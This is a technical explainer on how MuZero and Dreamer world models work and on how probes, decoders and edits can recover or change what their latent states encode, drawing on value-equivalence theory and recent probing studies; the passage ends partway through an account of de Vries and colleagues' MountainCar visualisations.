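# Reading and Editing the Latent States of MuZero and Dreamer World Models

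## How do MuZero and Dreamer use a learned model, and how can its states be examined?

MuZero and Dreamer are reinforcement learning agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose their actions or to practise them. DeepMind researchers introduced MuZero in 2019. It matched the best existing program at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games, without being given the rules of any of them. Dreamer is a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and co-workers. Its third version, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, from controlling simulated robots to playing Minecraft. Both agents compress their observations into a vector of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how it changes when the agent acts. These numbers are unlabelled, so anyone who wants to know what future the model predicts, or to correct the prediction, must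 first find out what they stand for.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In chess the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward stays at zero until the game ends, when it becomes 1, 0 or −1. A policy assigns a probability to every action the agent could take in a state. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

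$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. MuZero's Atari runs and DreamerV3 both use γ = 0.997, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about three quarters as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward.

An agent can learn a policy and a value from real experience alone, but Oh points out that this takes a great many interactions, which can be slow, expensive or unsafe in robotics or driving. A world model is a learned network that predicts what follows from an action, so it can generate more experience through computation. It has to work from observations because the agent seldom sees the full state. For example, one frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

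### MuZero searches through latent states

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which consists of three networks trained together. The encoder turns recent observations into a latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function computes a policy and a value from any latent state.

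$$s^0 = \mathrm{encoder}(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = \mathrm{dynamics}(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = \mathrm{prediction}(s^k)$$

The superscript k counts steps into a hypothetical future, and t counts real time. Unrolling means applying the dynamics function repeatedly with no new observation. So $s^0$ is an encoded state, computed from the game's real history, while $s^1$, $s^2$ and later states are imagined states. The encoder's input covers the last 8 positions in Go and shogi, the last 100 in chess, and the last 32 frames and actions in Atari. The latent state keeps a spatial layout of 256 planes, each the size of the board in board games and 6 by 6 in Atari. A chess position of 64 squares becomes more than 16,000 numbers, so the latent state is large enough to represent the position.

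Before each move MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible action sequences. The root of the tree is the encoded state of the present moment, and every other node is an imagined state. Each branch, meaning an action a from a node s, carries a visit count N, an average value Q, and the policy prior P, which is the probability that the prediction function gave to that action. One simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, at each node taking the action that maximises

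$$Q(s,a) + C(n)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad C(n) = 1.25 + \log\Big(1 + \frac{n+1}{19652}\Big)$$

where n is the number of times the search has already taken any action from node s. The Q term favours actions that have led to high predicted values. The term after it is a bonus for actions that the prior recommends and the search has neglected. Suppose the search has passed through a node 100 times. An action with a prior of 0.1 that it has never tried gets a bonus of about 1.26, and the same action after nine tries gets about 0.13. MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, so the untried action wins and the search looks at it at least once. The logarithm hardly matters at this scale, since it lifts C(n) only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 visits.

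When a simulation reaches an action that is not yet in the tree, the dynamics function computes the new latent state and the reward, and the prediction function computes the new node's policy and value. MuZero then updates each branch on the path back to the root. It adds the discounted sum of the predicted rewards below the branch to the discounted value of the new node, averages the result into the branch's Q, and adds one to its N. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then samples a move with probabilities proportional to the visit counts at the root, sharpening them as training goes on to favor the most visited action.

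MuZero's search tree differs from one built by a chess program that knows the rules. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had a simulator and excluded illegal moves throughout the tree. MuZero excludes them only at the root, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the tree, Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network having learned to give almost no probability to actions that never occurred in its training games. The search also doesn't stop when a game would be over, because the network learns to keep predicting the same value past the end. Some nodes may therefore correspond to no position that could arise on a board, which matters when trying to read a position from a node.

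Training uses recorded games. The encoder receives the observations up to a sampled moment, and the dynamics function then unrolls for K = 5 steps along the actions that the agent really took. At each step the loss compares the three predictions with what the record shows:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(p^k, \pi_{t+k})\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

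Here u is the observed reward and π is the policy that the search produced at that step, so the prior learns to predict the search's policy. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for the position after them. The last term keeps the weights small. MuZero omits the reward term in board games because they give no reward before the end.

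The loss doesn't train the model to reproduce the screen or board it receives at the first step, or to predict the next one. It also doesn't require the imagined state $s^3$ to match the encoded state of the position three moves later, as long as the two yield the same rewards, values and policies. A model that gets rewards and values right is called value equivalent, whatever else it leaves out. Training unrolls the model for only five steps, but the search tree can go deeper, so a long search may rely on latent states further ahead than any checked in training.

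How much search improves on the raw policy depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, playing strength kept rising with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy prior. A person examining the search in Go would therefore be looking at something that changes the move, whereas in many Atari games the move was largely settled before the search began.

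### Dreamer practises on imagined trajectories

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, whose world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The model's latent state has two parts, h and z. The memory h is a deterministic vector that the network updates at every step. To produce z, the network outputs a set of discrete probability distributions and draws a sample from each. Three equations relate h and z.

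$$h_t = \mathrm{sequence}(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The sequence model first computes the new memory from the old latent state and the last action, without using the new observation $x_t$. If $x_t$ is available, the encoder then draws $z_t$ from the distribution q. Otherwise, the dynamics predictor draws $\hat z_t$ from the distribution p, which depends only on the memory. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) uses the statistical names for these distributions, posterior for q and prior for p. For example, when an agent is about to turn a corner in a maze, p should spread its probability over the things that might be there, and once the frame arrives, q should concentrate on the one that is. During unrolling only p is available, and the sequence model and dynamics predictor together do what a single dynamics function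 does in MuZero.

An encoded state in Dreamer can therefore include information from earlier frames as well as the current one. If the agent walks past a door and turns away, only h can still hold the door's position. Anyone examining these vectors has to decide whether to look at h, z or the two joined together, and the results may differ.

Three further networks work from h and z. One predicts the reward, one predicts whether the episode continues, and the decoder rebuilds the observation. The training loss has three parts, with weights 1, 1 and 0.1:

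$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

The prediction loss penalises errors in the observation x, the reward r and the continuation flag c. Its first term is the reconstruction loss, which MuZero lacks. The dynamics and representation losses both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The operator sg ("stop gradient") holds one side fixed so that only the other side learns. The dynamics loss moves the prediction p towards the encoder's output, and the representation loss, at a tenth of the strength, moves the encoder towards codes that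 are easier to predict. Dreamer thus directly penalises the gap between imagined and encoded z. The floor of 1 switches the penalty off once the divergence falls below one nat, about 1.44 bits. Hafner and colleagues added the floor because a model can otherwise make its dynamics trivially predictable by encoding almost nothing. With the floor, a small mismatch at every step also goes unpenalised.

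Dreamer's hidden state is shaped mostly by the pixel reconstruction loss. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), a paper on a variant without reconstruction, this loss ensures that "all information about the observations must pass through the model hidden state". On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the learning signal from reconstruction or the one from reward and value prediction. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, whereas most earlier agents had relied on reward and value prediction.

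Behaviour comes from two more networks. The actor is Dreamer's policy, and the critic estimates value. Neither learns from a search. Training takes latent states from recorded experience, lets the actor choose an action, unrolls the model one step, and repeats this up to a horizon of 16 steps, all without the environment. The critic then learns to predict a return that mixes the imagined rewards with its own estimates:

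$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\,c_t\,\big[\,v_t + \lambda\,(R_{t+1} - v_t)\,\big] \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad R_T = v_T$$

When λ is near 1, the return depends mostly on the rewards the model predicts over the whole imagined trajectory; when λ is near 0, it depends mostly on the critic's next estimate. The value at the last step estimates the rewards beyond the horizon. The actor's update makes an action more likely when its return exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely when it falls below, with a small bonus for randomness. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on recorded trajectories with real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones, to keep its estimates tied to reality. The actor trains only on the model's forecasts, so it also learns from the model's errors.

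### What runs at decision time

Before each move, MuZero runs a search that calls its three networks many times. The search produces a tree with a latent state at every node and a value and visit count on every branch. The most visited line through that tree is the closest thing MuZero has to an explicit plan.

In standard Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues select actions by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning", so there is no search to examine. At each step the sequence model updates h, the encoder draws z from the new frame, and the actor outputs an action. The critic, reward predictor, decoder and dynamics predictor do not run. An observer can still unroll the model with the actor's own choices to forecast the agent's behaviour. The forecast may be accurate, but the agent did not use it to pick the action.

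This difference also affects attempts to control the agents. Overwriting a value inside MuZero's search tree may change its move, because the selection rule uses the new number on the next simulation. Dreamer's actions stay the same if someone overwrites its critic's output after training, because the critic influences them only by training the actor. To steer Dreamer through its critic, an overseer would have to retrain the actor or add a planning step that the standard agent does not have.

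### Probes, decoders and edits

A probe is a small model that someone trains on frozen latent states to predict a known variable, such as the angle of a pole or the piece on a square. The world model's weights do not change while the probe learns, so success means that the information was already there. Researchers often score the result with R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

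where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. Since the denominator is the spread of the variable in the test data, the same error can earn very different scores. A probe that misses a pole's angle by 2° scores almost 1 if the data cover the full circle, and about 0 if the pole never strays more than a couple of degrees from upright. This is one reason to test on varied data. It is also a reason to report errors in degrees or centimetres, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, do on three simulated control tasks. They collected 1,000 test episodes with random actions, chosen to reach a wide range of physical states that a trained agent might never visit.

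Probe results also depend on the power of the probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the latent numbers, and a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. To see what each can miss, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the learned model with the exact simulator of CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. As soon as they passed the true state through a scrambling function that loses no information, linear probes did badly, while nonlinear probes stayed at an R² of 1. A low linear score may therefore mean only that the variable is encoded nonlinearly. In another version, they left the state alone and added noise to the simulator that the planner used. Both kinds of probe stayed at 1 while the task reward fell, because a probe tests what a state contains and not whether the model moves that state forward correctly. To measure how well the model does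 this, they use latent rollout consistency, which applies the R² formula to imagined states with the encoded states as the target.

A nonlinear probe may score well because of its own capacity rather than because the latent state encodes the target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use a probe with a first layer 128 units wide. On a Dreamer latent state of 1,536 numbers, that layer has nearly 200,000 weights, and a network of that size can memorise much of its training set. Neighbouring frames of an episode are also nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. To guard against this, they split the data by whole episodes, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They also train a control probe on shuffled labels, which removes the link between state and target, and report every error as a percentage of the control's error. A score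 near 100% means that the probe did no better than the control.

An untrained network is also needed as a control, because the variable may be easy to read from the input, and shuffled labels don't test for that. MuZero's encoder receives the board itself, and an encoder with random weights would still preserve much of it, so a probe could recover many pieces from a network that had learned nothing. The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores measures what training contributed. This comparison is more informative for imagined states, because a random dynamics function would not be expected to move the pieces according to the rules. Imagined states also need a baseline that assumes nothing has changed. A chess move alters at most four of the 64 squares, so a probe that simply reported the old position after one imagined move would get at least 60 squares right.

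An experimenter also has to choose which states to train the probe on. If a probe trained on encoded states fails on imagined ones, the model may have lost the variable or may represent it differently in imagined states. Training a second probe on imagined states can distinguish these cases.

A decoder is a network that turns a latent state back into an observation, so researchers don't have to choose which variables to look for in advance. Dreamer learns a decoder during training. Hafner and colleagues gave the model 5 images and a sequence of actions, then decoded the next 45 frames it predicted, for a maze and for a four-legged robot. MuZero has no decoder, so a researcher has to train one afterwards on frozen latent states. Decoded images are easier to check by eye than a table of scores, but also easier to read too much into. A decoder trained on real frames tends to produce realistic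 frames, so it may show an object sharply even when the latent state represents it only vaguely.

Probes and decoders show what a latent state contains, but a variable can be present without influencing any action. To test for influence, the experimenter edits the latent state, a value or the weights behind them, then continues running the agent and checks whether its behaviour changes as the reading implied. A common method is to move the state along the direction a linear probe found and compare the result with a random change of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will change something. How long an edit lasts depends on the architecture. MuZero encodes the root afresh from observations at every move, so a change to the latent state is lost at the next search unless the experimenter repeats it. In Dreamer, the encoder draws a new z at each frame, but h carries over, and a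 change to either one affects the next h.

### The families as they stand in 2026

Newer agents have changed the components more than the division between searching with a model and practising inside it. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaces the RSSM with a network that compresses video frames into latent codes and a transformer, the architecture behind language models, that predicts the codes that follow. The policy still learns in imagination while the transformer stays frozen, and it obtained diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded play. On MuZero's side, *UniZero* (2024) keeps the tree search but replaces the recurrent dynamics function with a transformer that has access to a stretch of past latent states and is trained to predict the next one. TD-MPC2 sits between the two families. *VIGOR*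 (2026) classes it as a model without a decoder that picks actions by model-predictive control, in which the agent plans a short sequence, carries out the beginning and plans again. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) notes that TD-MPC2 is trained with a consistency loss, which compares each predicted latent state with the encoder's output for the real next observation. LeWorldModel, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), uses neither rewards nor reconstruction. It learns only to predict its next latent state, under a penalty that stops all states from collapsing into one, and plans towards a goal image by sampling action sequences and refining the best. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train one such model that can either act directly or plan at decision time. Measurement studies still usually use the older systems. Both Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider and the experiments in *world2vec*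 (2026) use DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on small simulated control tasks.

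## What does training oblige a latent state to contain?

MuZero's loss sets no target for the step from one latent state to the next, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. The theory of value equivalence describes how much of the environment such a model can get wrong while the agent still chooses good actions.

### Models that agree on values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the idea through the Bellman update. Take any function v that gives every state a number, and a policy π. The update replaces the number at s with the expected reward for one step plus the discounted number at the state that follows:

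$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\ s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Repeatedly applying the Bellman update for a policy π to any starting function converges to $v_\pi$, the value of following π. A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it has its own update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a chosen set of policies Π and set of functions V, when the two updates give the same result for every π in Π and every v in V.

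Each policy or function added to the sets is another condition a model must meet, so fewer models qualify. In an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the table of transition probabilities has about 4 million free entries. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound on how many of these entries the conditions leave free. Once the policies between them try every action in every state, each new function that is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones lowers that bound by 4,000. Leaving only the true model takes 1,000 such functions, as many as there are states, while an agent that learns the value of a single policy supplies only one.

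Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, two moves from a goal that gives a reward of 1, with a discount of 0.9. The first move gives no reward and the second gives 1, so the agent's position has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A vase by the wall is either whole or broken, but no reward depends on it, so the value is 0.9 in both cases. Whether a value-equivalent model may ignore the vase depends on V, the set of functions for which the model's Bellman updates must match the environment's. If V includes the function that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, the model must correctly predict the chance that the vase will be broken at the next step, because the update for that function depends on it.

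Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the condition by requiring agreement only after k updates in a row:

$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi, V) = \{\tilde m : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^k_\pi v = \mathcal{T}^k_\pi v \ \text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi,\ v\in V\}$$

This is the order-k class. Imagine a model in which the vase flips between whole and broken at every step. It is wrong after one step and right again after two. For policies that take no notice of the vase, the model therefore fails at order one and qualifies at order two, and at four and six as well. In general, a model in the order-k class also belongs to the order-K class whenever k divides K, as long as V contains the results of its own updates. As k grows, the starting function counts for less and less, and in the limit only the policies' values remain. The limit is the proper value equivalence class, the set of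 all models in which every policy in Π has its true value:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi\}$$

In a proper model the vase may flip, vanish or never appear. Grimm and colleagues prove that a variable like this makes the proper class strictly larger than the order-one class over all functions, if no policy in Π has a value that depends on it. A policy that turns back on seeing a broken vase violates this condition, because its value is 0.9 in one case and 0 in the other. A proper model for that policy must therefore track whether the vase is broken.

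Proper models are still good enough to plan with. If every deterministic policy has its true value in the model, then the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. But when Grimm and colleagues sampled trajectories from one proper model of a four-room grid, they found many diagonal moves, which the environment forbids. Anyone who unrolled that model to find out where the agent was heading would see a path the agent could never follow.

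### How closely MuZero's loss matches the theory

The 2021 paper ties this to MuZero with an inequality. For some constant C and the agent's policy π,

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{MuZero loss}\big] \ \ge\ \big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^K_\pi v_\pi \big\rVert^2$$

where K is the number of unrolled steps. Updates with the true environment would leave $v_\pi$ unchanged, so the right-hand side measures how far K updates with the model move it. Driving MuZero's loss to zero drives this error to zero too.

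Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation simplifies many details. It uses squared errors where MuZero uses categorical ones, leaves out the policy loss, treats the search's value estimate as equal to the network's own, and assumes that value errors are not concentrated in a few states. It also covers only the policy that generated the data, whereas the guarantee about planning requires all deterministic policies. A tree search explores some moves that this policy would rarely make. To cover more policies, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies and trained the model on their values as well, which raised MuZero's median score over 57 Atari games in runs of 500 million frames.

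The bound is harder to apply when outcomes are random, because the recorded returns vary and the loss cannot reach zero. A trained agent may therefore minimise the loss and still have a large value error. *λ-models* (2023) and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) both show that the loss can be minimised in the wrong place even if the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and the model samples its own toss. The loss then compares each sampled state with the wrong outcome half the time, so it pulls both values towards 0.5. MuZero's original dynamics function instead returns one latent state for both outcomes, with the average as its value, so that state cannot record which outcome occurred. The size of the value errors in trained agents has to be measured.

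### The vase under MuZero's loss

In the corridor, the training targets for a whole vase and a broken one are identical at every step of the unrolling. The value is 0.9 and then 1, the rewards are 0 and then 1, and the recommended move is always forward. An encoder that maps both situations to the same latent state therefore incurs no extra loss. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes proper models as abstractions that may merge situations whose action values agree. A probe trained on the merged states would receive the same input with two labels. If the vase is broken in half the episodes, the probe is right half the time, no better than chance.

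The loss allows this merging but does not require it. The encoder receives the vase in its input and has thousands of numbers to spare in its output, so it can keep the vase and predict rewards, values and policies just as well. Only the small penalty on large weights might favour dropping the vase, depending on how the network represents it. Whether or not a probe finds the vase, the result would therefore not show that training required the latent state to keep or drop it. Decoding boards from the latent states of trained MuZero networks is one way to find out which details survive in practice.

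Merging the whole-vase and broken-vase states causes prediction errors once a reward depends on the vase. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −0.5 for knocking over a whole vase and 0 for bumping into a broken one. If the vase is whole half the time, the best prediction from a merged state is −0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 every time. These errors affect training only if the record contains bumps. If the agent always walks past the vase, training does not push the encoder to represent it, even though the penalty exists. Nor does training push the encoder to represent harms that the reward leaves out, which are often what an overseer most wants to read from the latent state.

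### What other objectives require

Dreamer is trained to reconstruct each frame, including the vase. But an object of 4 pixels in a 64 × 64 frame is about 0.1% of the image, and a decoder that always drew a blend of the whole and broken vases would be wrong only in those 4 pixels. The loss therefore gives Dreamer only a weak incentive to encode the vase, and early in training the error from the rest of the scene far outweighs it. Once the agent turns away, the vase no longer appears in the frames, and remembering it in h reduces the loss only if it comes back into view.

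The same weakness matters more when the task depends on the small object, as when the 4 pixels are a ball that the agent has to catch. MuZero's loss now heavily penalises a latent state that loses the ball, because the value depends on where the ball is. In Dreamer the ball is still only 0.1% of the image that the reconstruction term covers, so the rest of the pressure to encode it has to come from reward prediction. Grimm and colleagues also prove that when model capacity is limited, the model that best fits the observed transitions may fail to be value equivalent, even when the same class contains one that is. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, raise the opposite worry, that reconstruction fills the latent state with backgrounds that can distract the learner.

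A consistency loss trains imagined states to match encoded ones, but it doesn't determine what information they contain. If the encoder drops a vase that appears in the observation, both states lack it and the loss doesn't penalize the omission. If the encoder keeps the vase, the dynamics function has to carry it forward, so a probe that works on encoded states should also work on imagined ones. On its own, the loss can be minimized by making every latent state identical, which is useless, so agents combine it with other training signals or a penalty against this collapse.

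| Training signal | Example | What the loss penalises | A broken vase in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, values and policies | MuZero | Errors in those predictions | Omitting it costs nothing |
| Reconstruction | DreamerV3 | Errors in the redrawn frame | Omitting it costs a little, in 0.1% of the pixels |
| Consistency, alongside rewards and values | TD-MPC2 | A gap between imagined and encoded states | Omitting it costs nothing, but if the encoder keeps it the dynamics must too |
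| Next latent state, with a penalty on collapse | LeWorldModel | Latent states that are hard to predict or all alike | The loss leaves it open; a vase that stays put is easy to predict |
| Actions, inferred from successive states | Inverse models | Wrongly inferred actions | Omitting it costs nothing unless an action changes the vase |

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes that one probe cannot evaluate both a latent state built to predict and one built to choose actions. It also says that when a policy improves by training inside Dreamer's model, the latent state must have captured structure relevant to behaviour, though a person may still be unable to interpret it. In the three models that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, high reward did not imply faithful latent dynamics. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026)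 holds that, in general, a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. The training signal serves the agent's purpose, which may differ from an overseer's.

### What predicting costs can recover

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a classical problem, mathematicians can say exactly when predicting costs (rewards with the sign reversed) is enough to learn the state. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, the agent sees a noisy linear function of the state, and the cost is quadratic in state and action. When the system is known, the best controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the history of observations and actions, then chooses an action that is a linear function of that estimate.

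Tian and colleagues ask whether an agent can learn this controller without predicting observations. Their method collects n trajectories with random actions and fits the sum of the next few costs as a quadratic function of the history. Factorising the fitted matrix gives the encoder, and further regressions on the resulting latent states give the dynamics and the cost function. They prove that with enough trajectories, and with high probability, the learned controller's excess cost over the best one has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The other comes from the first few steps, before the actions have had time to move the state in every direction, and shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many trajectories.

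The proof assumes that the system settles down when left alone, that the actions can steer the state anywhere within a fixed number of steps, and that the noise and the system's matrices satisfy certain bounds. The most important assumption here is cost observability, which means that every difference in the state shows up in the costs within a fixed number of steps. A cart whose cost is its squared position illustrates why several costs are summed. Suppose its position p changes to 0.9p + 0.5w at each step, where w is its velocity. Two carts at p = 1, one with w = 0 and the other with w = 1, both have a cost of 1 now. At the next step their costs are 0.81 and 1.96, which reveals the difference in velocity. A vase that never affects any cost violates the assumption, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

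Even under these assumptions, the method recovers the state estimate only up to a change of coordinates. After a rescaling, the cost depends on the squared length of the latent vector, which a rotation leaves unchanged. This doesn't affect a linear probe, because a linear function can undo the rotation. The second part of the work, which Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, extends the guarantees to problems with no fixed end and includes a method that learns its dynamics from predicted costs alone, as MuZero does. If the dynamics are trained on only one predicted step, the imagined states may end up in different coordinates from the encoded ones. Tian, Zhang and colleagues propose predicting several steps or aligning the coordinates explicitly. MuZero predicts five steps, but the theorem covers linear systems, not MuZero's neural networks. If the coordinates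 are misaligned, a probe trained on encoded states could miss a variable that the imagined states still contain.

### World models recovered from behaviour

A different line of theory starts from what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes a goal as input and chooses actions. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives between such sequences. The agent fails at a rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, meaning that it achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the state in full, it can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities P do not change. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy then determines an estimate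 of every transition probability with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses either-or goals. An experimenter could have the agent choose between two goals for a run of attempts at an action, one met if some outcome occurs at most r times and the other if it occurs more than r times. A competent agent pursues the likelier alternative, so the experimenter can roughly estimate the outcome's probability from the value of r at which the agent's choice switches. For an event with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound on the error in this estimate is about 0.07, and at depth 1,001 it is about 0.02. For an event with probability 0.01 at depth 101, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the competence condition without learning much about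 rare events.

The depth of the goals is essential, as Richens and colleagues also prove that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error. They leave open what an agent that sees only part of the state must learn. Going by its title, the 2026 follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to that case.

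Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from action values instead. Q(s, a, g) is the expected discounted reward under goal g after taking action a in state s, and it satisfies

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big]$$

Here V is the value of the next state under the same goal. Given the agent's action values, policy and rewards, only P is unknown, and each goal supplies one linear equation for it. Their method, P-learning, searches for the P that best satisfies these equations. They prove that in a finite stochastic environment, as many goals as there are states suffice for almost every choice of rewards, which matches the count for value equivalence. A single goal is not enough in general, whatever collection of policies and discount factors is used. In a finite deterministic environment, one goal suffices for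 almost every reward function, because P-learning only has to find the next state whose bracketed term equals Q.

The vase is one of the exceptions that "almost every" allows. The whole and broken cases give the same bracketed term, so no procedure can use the values to tell them apart. Adding a little random reward to every state would separate them. But exact values are a strong requirement for a neural network, and if the smallest separation were 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the learned values could defeat any method in the worst case.

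Letcher and colleagues got better results than this suggests. They trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The learned values were crude, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained only inside that model were close to optimal at reaching a target velocity, though no training goal had involved velocity. The experiments used small environments in which the agent saw the whole state, and the method works only with agents that learn action values.

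MuZero and Dreamer usually train on one reward at a time, so neither set of theorems applies to them directly. Even if one did, a world model recovered from the agent would not have to be in its latent states. Richens and colleagues work from the policy alone, without access to its activations, and say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, whatever the agent uses it for. Suppose an agent has learned to pass through a door that opens on 70% of attempts. The network's weights could encode that figure implicitly, as a tendency to prefer the door under some goals and a detour under others. The agent's explicit dynamics function might predict the door badly while the policy still works, because the agent gets a new observation after every real step. A probe could then fail to find the 70% in any latent state, although an experimenter could work it out from the agent's choices after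 giving it enough either-or goals.

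## Can game positions be recovered from MuZero's latent states?

MuZero's loss lets the network discard any detail that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies, so only inspecting trained networks can show whether a latent state still holds the game position. In an early study, *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained a MuZero agent on MountainCar, where a car without enough power to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The car's state is two numbers, position and velocity, and the agent's latent state had only four. They plotted the latent states in three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

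At the start of training, all situations mapped to the same small part of the latent space. The latent states then spread out, and by the end the grid of positions and velocities had become a curved, unevenly stretched sheet. The encoder receives position and velocity as input, so this shows only that the latent states kept that information. The arrangement of the sheet is more informative, because it reflects differences in value. In MountainCar, two nearly identical states can have very different values, because a slightly faster car gets over the hill and a slightly slower one rolls back. Such states lay far apart in the latent space, with low values on one side and high values on the other. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the network groups states that the car can quickly move between. But MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that the car can quickly move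 between also have similar values, and the plots can't show whether the network grouped states by travel time or by value.

Part of the shape comes from the way MuZero rescales each latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. When a latent state has four numbers, this leaves only two free to vary. The constraint would hardly matter in a latent state of thousands of numbers.

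The plots also showed that encoded and imagined states differ. De Vries and colleagues plotted one successful run as two paths through the latent space. They produced one path by encoding every real observation, and the other by encoding only the initial observation and unrolling the dynamics function along the same actions. The two paths separated, and the imagined states occupied a different region of the space. This also happened in repeated experiments, and nothing in MuZero's loss prevents it. A probe trained on encoded states would therefore receive unfamiliar inputs as soon as the model started to unroll.

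De Vries and colleagues tried two extra penalties to bring the paths together:

$$\ell_{\text{contrastive}} = \sum_{k\ge1} \big\lVert \mathrm{encoder}(o_{t+k}) - s^k \big\rVert^2 \qquad \ell_{\text{decoding}} = \sum_{k\ge1} \big\lVert o_{t+k} - \mathrm{decoder}(s^k) \big\rVert^2$$

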